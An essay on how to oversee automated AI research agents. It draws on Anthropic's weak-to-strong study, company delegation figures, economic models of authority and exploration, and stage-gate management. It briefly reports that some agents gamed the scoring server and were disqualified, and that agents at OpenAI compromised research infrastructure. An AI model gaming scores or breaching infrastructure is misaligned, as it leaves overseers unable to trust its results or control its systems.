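# How to oversee automated AI research agents without stifling their usefulness

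## AI research agents and what there is to oversee

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research by itself, such as proposing an idea, writing the code to test it, running the experiment and reporting the result. Most are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can also run programs and work on one request for hours. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, use such agents to help build their next models. People oversee the agents by directing, checking, stopping or correcting their work.

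Firms have long found human research departments hard to oversee. Managers want new results, cannot tell beforehand which projects will yield them, and usually know less about the work than the people doing it. AI agents are even harder to oversee because they produce code and results faster than anyone can read them.

### One research cycle, from idea to report

A manager who wants to oversee an agent first needs to know which decisions the agent is making. Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), broke the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress; O\*NET is a database that economists use to see what people do in about 1,000 American jobs.) The tasks fall into six phases:

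- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue, where to put people and computing power.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and testing models, and keeping the machines going.
- **Analyse:** what the experiments and models show.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

A company can delegate some of these phases and keep others. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study Anthropic published in April 2026, is a useful example because its agents went through the whole cycle many times. They worked on a problem from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem is whether a future system more capable than its human supervisors can still learn what they want from their imperfect instruction. In the experiment, a small model, the "teacher",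 stands in for the humans, and a larger one, the "student", stands in for the more capable system. The student learns from examples the teacher has labelled, some of them incorrectly, and the question is how far it can outperform the teacher.

The score for this is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained by teacher} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers} - \text{teacher}}$$

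Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the student reaches 75% by learning from the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of one means it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise this score. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. Each copy had its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. A server outside the sandboxes held the correct answers and returned a PGR for the predictions an agent submitted.

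One of the resulting methods shows what a cycle contains. People made most of the decisions before the agents started. They chose the problem, the two models, the data and the score, and gave each agent a deliberately vague direction. The agents chose the specific ideas. In this case the idea was that labels the teacher is confident about carry more signal, so the student should see those first. The student went twice through the more confident half of the examples, then three times through all of them with smaller adjustments, so that the noisy examples would not erase what it had already learned. The agent had to code this, using some ready-made helper functions, and train the student, which took less than two hours per run. For analysis it had the score from the server, which was 0.68 for this method, and agents usually also removed parts of a method one at a time to see which mattered.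 The agent shared its work by posting on the forum and uploading its code, which the other eight agents could read and build on.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents' best method reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 for each hour that an agent worked. The comparison was uneven because the agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would work 112. The agents were also free to invent methods, while the people were tuning known ones. Still, $18,000 is cheap for a result like this.

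The result's value outside the experiment is less clear. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), a plainer account of the same work, describes tests of the two best methods on new tasks. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, though the coding score was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, they found no statistically significant gain, though they tested only that one method, and in a fairly simple way. Some agents also gamed the score, and the researchers had to detect and disqualify those entries. The 0.97 is therefore good evidence that agents can quickly improve a score on a fixed measure, but rather weak evidence that they had found a generally better way to train models.

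### How far companies have delegated research

In the study, people kept most of the first phase and handed over nearly everything else. Daily work at the companies is divided in roughly the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of those about how to do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

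OpenAI also used Epoch AI's phases to sort the text its agents produced. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Agents could be doing a good deal of planning that a word count would barely show, because a decision to drop one line of work and double another takes a sentence, while the resulting code may take a hundred thousand words.

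The quantity of delegated work is easier to establish. Until June 2026 the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Emberson fitted the recent trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August agents working interactively with staff were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. These figures measure time and money spent, so an agent that spends a night on a bad idea adds as much to them as one that spends it on a good idea.

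OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks of different lengths, counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention. An overseer who left the agents alone on tasks of that length would therefore have had fewer successes.

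Newer figures released in November show that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. A single rule about how closely to watch the agents would therefore suit one of these jobs badly.

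Anthropic's figures look higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a 76% success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks for May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' rates are not really comparable, because the tasks and judges differ (Anthropic's judge was another copy of Claude).

The broadest estimate of delegation also comes from Anthropic. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic released the figure in September, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) publicized it. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind it. Epoch AI rates the automation of each task from 0 to 5, and on its scale "leads" is level 4, which means the AI completes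 most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Only at level 5, "autonomous", is the person mostly no longer involved. If Anthropic uses "leads" in about the same sense, people were still supervising that quarter of its research work in August and approving the output.

Outsiders can check little of this. AP (2026) reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than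 one way.

### What an overseer has to trade off

Autonomy is the set of decisions that an agent or a research unit may make without asking first. It can cover some decisions and not others. For example, the agents in the weak-to-strong study could choose any method but had no say in the scoring. Accountability is the duty to report on decisions and bear their consequences. A research unit can have a lot of both, as when a laboratory director spends a budget freely for three years and then loses the post if the work produces nothing.

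How much autonomy is safe depends heavily on whether anyone can tell good work from bad afterwards. Wen and colleagues call their problem "outcome-gradable", meaning that a computer can score the result against a fixed measure. Agents are already very strong on such tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed the code up without failing correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. In open-ended research, however, the question, the evidence needed and the standard of success are matters of judgement. For example, no server can score a team's decision to study weak-to-strong supervision in the first place. Anthropic says it picked that problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems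 are much less tidy.

Some evidence suggests that agents are improving at the judgement too. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone on an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The test shows that newer models do better on it than older ones, but it cannot show that models choose better than researchers in general, because Anthropic selected moments when the human chose poorly.

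Researchers also have to choose between exploration, trying uncertain new approaches, and exploitation, improving approaches that already work. The organisation theorist James March made these terms standard in 1991. An agent with a method that scores 0.70 can tune it and probably get to 0.72, or it can try something untested that will most likely score near zero but might score 0.95. Oversight hinders the second option more, because an agent testing an unproven idea has few results to show a reviewer in the first week, whether or not the idea is good.

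A reviewer can make a false approval, which lets a bad project or result through, or a false rejection, which stops a good one. Every added check prevents some false approvals, but it also takes time and causes some false rejections. A hypothetical example shows how the balance shifts as reviewers add checks. Suppose there are 100 results, 80 good and 20 bad, and each check catches 60% of the bad results that reach it and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones.

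| | Bad results stopped | Good results lost |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Second check | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Third check | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The first check is well worth adding, but the third loses nearly two good results for every bad one it stops, because few bad results remain by then and many good ones still do. Real checks probably do worse, since the calculation assumes they fail independently, and a second reviewer tends to miss what the first missed.

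The third check is still well worth adding if a false approval does ten times the damage of a false rejection. Some false approvals in AI research are that bad or worse. OpenAI, for example, restricted its own research in the summer of 2026 after it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The same check would be a waste if a false approval led only to a failed attempt to raise a test score, which uses up a few hours of computing.

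Oversight also takes time, and waiting for approval delays agents more than human researchers. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study each worked almost 18 hours a day on average. If approval requested at five in the afternoon arrives at nine the next morning, a human researcher loses very little working time, but an agent that stops to wait loses sixteen hours. A five-day project has room for few such delays.

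## What autonomy and close accountability have cost firms

The most visible drawback of oversight is delay. Economists have also worked out that an overseer who looks closely into projects can leave researchers with less reason to find good ones. Leaving researchers alone costs money too, because they may prefer work that does little for the firm or keep a failing project going. The evidence on both problems comes from human employees, grant holders and paid volunteers in experiments.

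### How supervision can weaken initiative

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A director who signs twenty project proposals a week without time to read them has formal authority over the projects, but the people who wrote the proposals have real authority.

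Their model has an overseer and a researcher. (Economists call them the principal and the agent, and this kind of agent is a person.) They can carry out at most one of several projects, which they cannot tell apart at the start. Some are so bad that neither person would pick a project at random. The overseer's favourite project would bring her a profit of $B$. The researcher's favourite would bring him a private benefit of $b$, such as new skills, a better reputation or more enjoyable work. If they carry out his favourite, her expected profit is only $\alpha B$, and if they carry out hers, his expected benefit is only $\beta b$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean that their interests agree more.

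Either of them can investigate. The overseer learns what every project is worth with probability $E$, at a cost of $g_P(E)$ in time and effort. The researcher learns it with probability $e$, at a cost of $g_A(e)$. Both costs rise more and more steeply. If the overseer keeps the final say, their payoffs are:

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A = E\,\beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g_A(e)$$

An overseer who knows what the projects are worth picks the one she prefers. If she doesn't know and the researcher does, she approves his proposal, since she would do worse by guessing. If neither knows, they do nothing.

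The researcher keeps investigating until a little more effort costs him as much as it brings in:

$$(1-E)\,b = g_A'(e)$$

The left side shrinks as $E$ grows because his work affects the decision only when the overseer lacks the answer. The more often she has it, the less effort he puts into finding it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the researcher's cost is $be^2/2$, so that $e = 1-E$, and the overseer's best project is worth 100. The last two columns give the overseer's expected profit before subtracting the cost of her time.

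| Chance the overseer knows | Chance the researcher knows | Profit if α = 0.8 | Profit if α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 | 40 |
| 25% | 75% | 70 | 47.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 70 | 60 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 | 77.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 100 |

When an overseer's interests closely match those of the people she oversees, she does worse by investigating a quarter or half of the time than by never investigating, even if investigating is free. She does better only if she investigates more than 75% of the time. When their interests match poorly, more investigation always helps.

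These numbers depend heavily on the example's formula for the cost of the researcher's effort, and light checking would look better if the researcher reacted less to being checked.

The argument applies to choosing among projects whose merits nobody knows yet. Aghion and Tirole note that more checking improves behaviour when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or cheating on taxes. Looking for agents that have tampered with a scoring server is this kind of checking, so the argument is no reason to do less of it.

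If the overseer instead gives up the right to overrule the researcher, the payoffs become:

$$u_P^d = e\,\alpha B + (1-e)\,E B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A^d = e\,b + (1-e)\,E\,\beta b - g_A(e)$$

The researcher now works until $(1-\beta E)\,b = g_A'(e)$. Unless his interests and the overseer's agree perfectly, the left side is larger than before, so he investigates more. The overseer investigates less, because her knowledge now matters only when he has none. Delegation benefits the overseer when his extra effort is worth more to her than the control she loses.

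Suppose the overseer knows the best project from experience, without searching, with probability $E$. If $E$ is at least $\alpha$, she should clearly keep the decision, because her own knowledge is worth at least as much to her as the researcher's favourite project. Firms should therefore keep decisions in areas they know well, and have more reason to delegate in unfamiliar ones. Aghion and Tirole also expect firms to keep decisions that strongly affect other departments, because one manager's favourite project may be bad for everyone else.

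Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, objected that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so delegation is only informal. This is true of AI agents, which a company can stop at any time. Aghion and Tirole's partial answer is that a boss can build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, or take on so many subordinates that she plainly has no time to interfere. For this reason, the most profitable firm in their model always overloads its managers to some extent.

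AI companies have overloaded their staff without planning it as a management technique. When agents log six hours of work for every hour an employee works, as at Anthropic in August, staff probably approve a lot of work they have not had time to understand, so they keep their formal authority but lose some of their real authority. Urgency adds to the problem in a version of the model where products go out of date, because the overseer spends less time checking when products date faster.

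Close control can also leave an overseer knowing less. In the model, a researcher may have early information that would make the overseer's investigation easier. If the overseer has the final say, the researcher gains from sharing that information only when $\beta$ is greater than $e$, meaning that he expects to benefit more from the overseer's choice than from the chance to propose his own. If their interests differ enough, he withholds the information.

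All this is theory, and Aghion and Tirole's evidence for it was mostly anecdotal. In one of their examples, General Electric's head office in the 1980s largely left the mature businesses alone, managing them through budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure. Research whose outcomes can be graded resembles the mature businesses because its performance is easier to measure.

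### Why early results should count for less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a researcher decides how hard to look for a good project. In *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011), the researcher chooses between a familiar method and an untested one.

The model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. The known method succeeds with probability $p$. The new method succeeds with an expected probability $q$ at the first attempt, which is lower than $p$. If that attempt succeeds, the estimate for the next one rises to $r$, which is higher than $p$. A researcher who explores tries the new method first, stays with it if it works and otherwise goes back to the known one. He can expect $q + qr + (1-q)p$ successes, against $2p$ from using the known method twice. Exploring is at least as good when:

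$$q \geq \frac{p}{1+r-p}$$

If the known method works half the time and a single success would prove that the new one always works, $q$ needs to be only one third for the new method to be worth trying. It will probably fail, but the first attempt improves the second decision. The threshold is lower if there are more periods or if colleagues can use the discovery, as agents in the weak-to-strong study could through their shared forum.

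The overseer sees only successes and failures, and the researcher can also shirk. If she wants him to use the known method, ordinary performance pay works well. If she wants him to explore, the best contract pays nothing for success in the first period, when the known method succeeds more often and a bonus would push him towards it. It rewards success in the second period, so a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. When the new method is very unlikely to succeed, the contract may even pay for an early failure, because failing early can be better evidence that he explored than succeeding twice.

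The overseer also has to commit in advance. A series of short contracts works for the known method, but it makes exploration more expensive to induce, and sometimes impossible. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also makes the known method more attractive. Manso also found that timely feedback matters for exploration, so even a researcher who won't be punished for failing needs to learn quickly that he has failed.

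### Testing the pay schemes

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory with a computerised lemonade stand. Participants ran it for 20 periods, choosing the location, recipe, colour and price, and saw their profit after each period. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so someone who moved there without changing much else would do badly at first.

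One group of 51 people received a fixed wage. A second group of 46 received half of all their profits. The remaining 47 received nothing for the first ten periods and half of their profits from the last ten.

| Pay | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | People at the school in the final period | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Share of all profits | 51% | 40% | 96 |
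| Share of later profits only | 82% | 80% | 111 |

People on a fixed wage could explore without risking their pay, but they put in less effort. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, while the other groups spent about 30. Only 55% of them kept careful records, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on later profits.

Two more groups had the delayed reward but were told that the experiment would end after ten periods if their profits were below 800 francs, the experiment's currency. They could reach 800 without exploring. In one group, only 45% of those who got past the ten periods finished at the school. Ederer and Manso promised the other group 250 francs if they were cut off, and the figure there was 65%. The threat undid much of the benefit of not counting early profits, and the payment restored some of it.

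In a second experiment, 30 people prospected for gold over two periods. One mountain yielded 100 nuggets half the time. The other did so either every time or never, and in one version it had a 35% chance of being the mountain that always did, just above the one-third threshold in Manso's model. A person paid 10% of all revenue would earn an average of 9.1 nuggets from exploring, after subtracting the cost of the extra effort, and 9.5 from the known mountain. An employer would have had to offer 27% of all revenue to make exploring worthwhile. When pay was 10% of second-period revenue only, exploring earned 5.6 and the best alternative earned 4.8. In line with the theory, 24 people explored under the delayed reward, compared with 9 under ordinary performance pay. On a fixed wage, 25 stayed at home.

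When the new mountain had only a 5% chance of being good, the employer's expected profit was 59 nuggets with the delayed reward and 76 with ordinary performance pay. The designers of the lemonade experiment had made sure there was a better option to find. Someone overseeing real research doesn't know whether one exists, and will sometimes pay for exploration when there is none.

### Scientists with time to fail

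The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, offers a chance to study the same question over years of real work. It funds biologists for five years at a time, often renews their funding and encourages them to take risks. It funds those it drops for another two years. Standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, last three to five years, have more specific aims and stop immediately if not renewed.

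*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tracks the work, through 2006, of 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compares them with two groups of NIH-funded scientists: 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to highly promising projects.

The institute picks outstanding scientists, who might have done better work than others even without the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from his or her record, and gave more weight to comparison scientists who resembled the appointees (propensity-score weighting). They also compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, so a constant difference in talent would cancel out (difference in differences).

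According to MIT News's account of a 2009 draft, the institute's scientists produced twice as many papers in the most-cited 5% of their fields as the prizewinners did, and three times as many in the top 1%. Compared with the MERIT group, they had about the same number in the top 5% but 50% more in the top 1%. The keywords on their papers were about 10% more varied than the prizewinners', a rough sign that they had moved into new topics. A wider range of journals also cited their papers.

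The published estimates against the prizewinners were smaller but still large, with 39% more papers overall and 96% more in the top 1%. The institute's scientists also had 35% more flops, which were papers cited less, after adjusting for age, than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign of risk-taking, since a committee that had merely spotted rising stars should have got more hits and fewer flops. But one would expect roughly 35% more flops from 39% more papers anyway, so the flops add little to the case, and the rise in top papers is better evidence.

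The main objection is still selection. The corrections work only for differences that show up in a scientist's record or stay constant over time. If the committee could recognise someone whose best idea was about to work out, that person would have improved under either funder. The two kinds of funding also differ in length, freedom and what happens after a failure, so the study cannot show which of these mattered. Manso, who devised the theory, also co-wrote both this study and the laboratory test. Azoulay told MIT News that the study's conclusion was not that the NIH should become a copy of the institute, and that the right mix of exploration and exploitation was an open question.

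Another study looked at what happens to risky work under ordinary grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth. The NIH renewed the riskiest less often on every measure:

| Measure of risk | Gap in renewal rate, percentage points |
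|---|---|
| Disrupting earlier work in the field | 11.1 |
| Extreme results, good or bad | 9.5 |
| Moving away from the scientist's own earlier work | 6.9 |
| Studying something unlike the rest of the field | 4.0 |

The 11.1-point gap means the most disruptive grants were about a quarter less likely to be renewed. The study includes only projects that had already won a grant, so the full penalty is probably larger.

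Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some of the penalty may be justified, since scientists can be overconfident and a failed project uses money that another could have had. But they suspect the penalty is too large, because it was steeper in novel areas and because the riskier grants that were renewed led to papers that patents cited more often. These are correlations, and the NIH may have had good reasons, not visible in the data, for refusing some renewals.

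### What autonomy has cost

Autonomy had costs in the experiments, where most people on a fixed wage left the gold in the ground. In firms, a bigger problem may be that people work hard on projects they should drop.

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. It compared established companies with small, young ones that had not yet developed a successful drug. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials look for early signs that a drug works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients and cost much more.

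The young companies were more likely to take a drug from Phase I into Phase II, but their Phase II results were much worse, and fewer of their drugs went on to Phase III or won approval. If their drugs had simply been weaker, one would expect the companies to have stopped more of them after Phase I. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to abandon their company's only viable drug, whereas managers with several could drop one and turn to another.

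The pattern was stronger among young companies with a lot of cash. This fits the idea that their managers lacked outside discipline, since they could carry on without persuading new investors. Another possible explanation is that shareholders in a company with one drug wanted the gamble, because stopping would have left them with little. Cash-rich companies may have differed in other ways too, but bad luck does not easily explain eager early decisions followed by poor results.

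These findings are compatible with Manso's because his explorer can go back to the known method if the new one fails, while a company with a single drug has nothing to go back to. Tolerance for failure helps only if someone admits the failure and stops. A manager whose job depends on the project is poorly placed to do either, however much he knows about it.

Autonomy can also lead each part of a firm to neglect the others. *R&D, Organization Structure, and the Development of Corporate Technological Knowledge* (Argyres and Silverman, 2004) compared large companies that ran research centrally with companies whose divisions ran their own. Patents from centralised research influenced later inventions more, and across a wider range of technologies. The evidence was mixed on whether centralised laboratories also drew on a wider range of earlier work.

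A division that pays for its own laboratory has little reason to fund work that mostly helps another division. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would correspond to a low $\alpha$, meaning that the division's favourite project is worth much less to the firm as a whole. But a company that already wanted broad, long-term research may have centralised for that reason. Patent citations also leave out much of the work a divisional laboratory exists to do, such as fixing a production problem by next month. The study is better evidence for central control over the general direction of research than over each experiment.

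In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) argued for an arrangement meant to avoid the problems of both autonomy and close accountability. A company puts exploratory work in a separate unit with its own staff, processes and culture, so that the existing business cannot judge it by the wrong standards. The heads of both units report to the same senior managers, who can move money and expertise between them and settle disputes.

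"The Ambidextrous Organization" (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in 15 business units. More than 90% of the attempts run by separate units that reported to the company's existing senior managers met their goals. About a quarter of those run inside existing departments succeeded, and none succeeded when run by cross-departmental teams or by separate teams without senior support.

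These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the 35 attempts were not a random sample and several came from the same business units. Companies also chose the structure for each attempt. Senior managers who set up a separate unit and supervise it personally have probably decided that the project matters, and may well give it more money and better people. The successful structure is defined partly by support from the top, and one of the unsuccessful ones partly by the lack of it, so some of the difference in results is built into the definitions. Ederer and Manso also point out that research on such organisations has mostly left out how companies pay the people in them. The cases are a good reason to try separate units, but they show little about how much separation itself contributes.

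### Which decisions to delegate, and how often to evaluate

The case for delegation is strongest for choosing a method or the next experiment, because the researcher usually knows more than a supervisor and a bad choice wastes only that project's budget. The agents in the weak-to-strong study had roughly this much freedom. The argument for central control applies to decisions that affect others, such as changing shared infrastructure or choosing which method to use in a full-sized model. It also applies to the measure of success, which a researcher could otherwise choose to suit the results.

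Whoever decides whether to end a project should have other uses for the money and lose nothing by stopping. That person still needs evidence from the researchers, who will provide it more readily if a failure does not count against them.

An overseer with limited time should probably also investigate a few projects fully rather than look briefly at everything. In the earlier table, with $\alpha$ at 0.8, an overseer who divides her attention equally between two projects can expect 70 from each, or 140 in total. If she investigates one fully and leaves the other alone, she can expect a total of 180. This assumes that fully understanding one project takes no more work than half-understanding two. That will often be false, but the difference of 40 is large enough to allow for some extra work.

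Aghion and Tirole describe a useful compromise in which the researcher starts without approval and the overseer can stop the project later, though doing so takes some effort. She therefore intervenes only when enough is at stake, which preserves some of his initiative. Stopping an AI agent's run takes almost no effort, so an overseer could interrupt every time she would have chosen differently. To avoid returning to close supervision, she would have to hold herself to a rule about when to step in.

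Everyone in the lemonade stand experiment saw their profits after every period. They explored least when all those profits counted towards their pay, or when poor early profits could end the experiment. The group whose early results had no consequences still explored, even though they saw their profits just as often. An overseer can therefore look at results as often as she likes, as long as she waits before using them to cut a budget or cancel a line of work.

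How long an overseer should wait for results depends on how long each attempt takes. Five years suits biologists whose experiments may take months. An agent that works 18 hours a day on training runs of up to two hours can finish at least 45 of them in five days, which may be enough to give an unusual idea a fair trial. A question that needs a month-long training run requires a much longer wait. AI agents may not respond to rewards and threats as people do, but even an agent with no fear of failure cannot finish exploring an idea if its overseer cancels the work after the first bad result.

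## Stage gates: deciding step by step whether to continue

Many firms divide a project into stages and decide before each one whether to pay for it. Managers call these decision points stage gates. They are meant to help a company stop paying for bad ideas without canceling good ones after the first bad result.

According to *The changing context of innovation management*, NASA was already reviewing its contractors' space projects this way in the 1960s. Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, later studied how successful firms developed new products. He turned their practices into a general method, which he named Stage-Gate in 1988. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* cites a survey in which about 54% of firms worldwide used it or something similar. He co-founded a company that sells the method, so his claims about its effectiveness are less reliable than his description of how it works.

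### How the process works

In Cooper's version, a major project goes through five stages after someone has had the idea.

| Stage | Work | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | A quick look at the market and the technology, mostly from a desk | A clear description of the idea |
| 2. Business case | Customer research, feasibility studies, financial analysis | A product definition and a plan |
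| 3. Development | Detailed design and engineering | A working prototype |
| 4. Testing | Trials with customers and trial production | Evidence that the product works and will sell |
| 5. Launch | Full production and marketing | A product on the market |

A gate comes before each stage. The team brings the deliverables it agreed on at the previous gate, such as test results and a financial analysis. The gatekeepers are senior managers from several departments who control the people and money that the next stage needs. They compare the deliverables with written criteria. These cover readiness, meaning whether the team has done the work the next stage depends on, and value, meaning whether the product would still earn enough after allowing for the chance that it fails. For larger projects, the leaders of the business join the gatekeepers from the third gate, just before development.

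They can make four decisions:

- **Go:** the project continues. The gatekeepers commit a budget and staff for the next stage and set a date for the next gate.
- **Kill:** all work and spending stop.
- **Hold:** the project is good enough, but the timing is wrong or a better project needs the same people.
- **Recycle:** the project looks promising, but the team's work fell short and it has to try again.

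The last two options are useful because a manager who can only approve or cancel a project has to treat a badly run test as evidence that the idea is bad.

Cooper compares the process to poker, where players bet more as they see more of the cards. The company spends little at first, when it knows little about the project, and uses each stage to gather the information it needs to decide whether to continue to the next.

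### Why gates pay, and when they stop paying

Suppose a company's ideas each cost 10 to develop and have a 5% chance of returning 100. Developing them all loses an average of 5 per idea. Now suppose the company first runs a test that costs 1 per idea and passes every good idea but only 20% of the bad ones. It then develops 24% of its ideas (the 5% that are good and the 19% that are bad but passed). On average, it spends 1 on testing and 2.4 on development per idea and gets back 5, so it gains 1.6.

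If the test also rejects half of the good ideas, the average return falls to 2.5. Development now costs 2.15 and the test still costs 1, so the company loses 0.65.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of ideas that are good, $s$ the share of good ideas that pass, $f$ the share of bad ideas that pass, $R$ the return on a good idea, $C$ the cost of development and $t$ the cost of the test. The average gain per idea is:

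$$psR - \left[ps + (1-p)f\right]C - t$$

With the numbers above, the company breaks even if the test passes about 64% of good ideas. Rejecting a good idea loses the company 90 in profit, while approving a bad one costs it 10. But bad ideas are nineteen times as common as good ones, so even a fairly inaccurate test can be worth having.

The cost of development matters just as much. The next table shows the average gain per idea as development gets cheaper and everything else stays the same.

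| Cost of development | Develop everything | Test passes all good ideas | Test rejects half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5.00 | 1.60 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 2.80 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.52 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.76 | 1.29 |

When development costs 2, the company should use the test only if it rarely rejects good ideas. When development costs 1, it should try every idea without testing, even if the test would never reject a good one.

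Much of research agents' work falls in the bottom rows. In the weak-to-strong study, a training run took less than two hours and an agent cost about $22 an hour, so each run cost at most about $44. If a researcher spends half an hour deciding whether to allow a run, that time probably costs the company more than the run itself. An automatic test costs almost nothing. If the test in the bottom row cost 0.1 instead of 1 and passed all the good ideas, it would raise the gain from 4.00 to 4.66.

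### When strict gates do harm

Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, surveyed 120 product development projects that used stage gates. They looked at how strictly gatekeepers applied their criteria, how inflexible each project became, whether the team failed to learn during the project, and how the product did in the market.

Projects were less flexible when gatekeepers repeatedly enforced strict, objective criteria. Inflexible projects more often failed to learn, especially when the technology in the firm's environment was changing quickly. For novel products, those failures were associated with worse market results.

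Jetter, Albar and Sperry (2016), in *The Practice of Project Management in Product Development*, describe how stage gates can keep a team on a plan it should change. To win approval, a team may commit to exact specifications early on, even against its better judgement. It then concentrates on getting through the next gate, although it may have learned something that should change the plan. Once senior managers have formally approved the project, it also becomes harder for anyone to suggest a different course or propose stopping.

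In Manso's model, researchers avoid a new method because an early failure would hurt them. The teams in this account have already chosen something new but cannot easily change it as they learn more.

Sethi and Iqbal also tested conditional approval, a popular remedy that lets a project proceed before it has met every criterion. It did not reduce the harm, possibly because it only gives the team a little more time to meet criteria that were set before the work began.

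A survey like this cannot establish the cause. Managers may have enforced the criteria most strictly on projects that already worried them, and those projects would have done worse anyway. Every project in the sample had gates, so the survey compares strict gates with lenient ones and does not show how the projects would have done without gates.

Strict gates can also reject projects that never had a fair trial. Trott and colleagues cite research on projects that had too few resources in their early stages. Such a project can look worse than it would have with more resources, and a manager who follows the process strictly may kill it. An agent's idea could easily be rejected the same way after one run with badly chosen settings.

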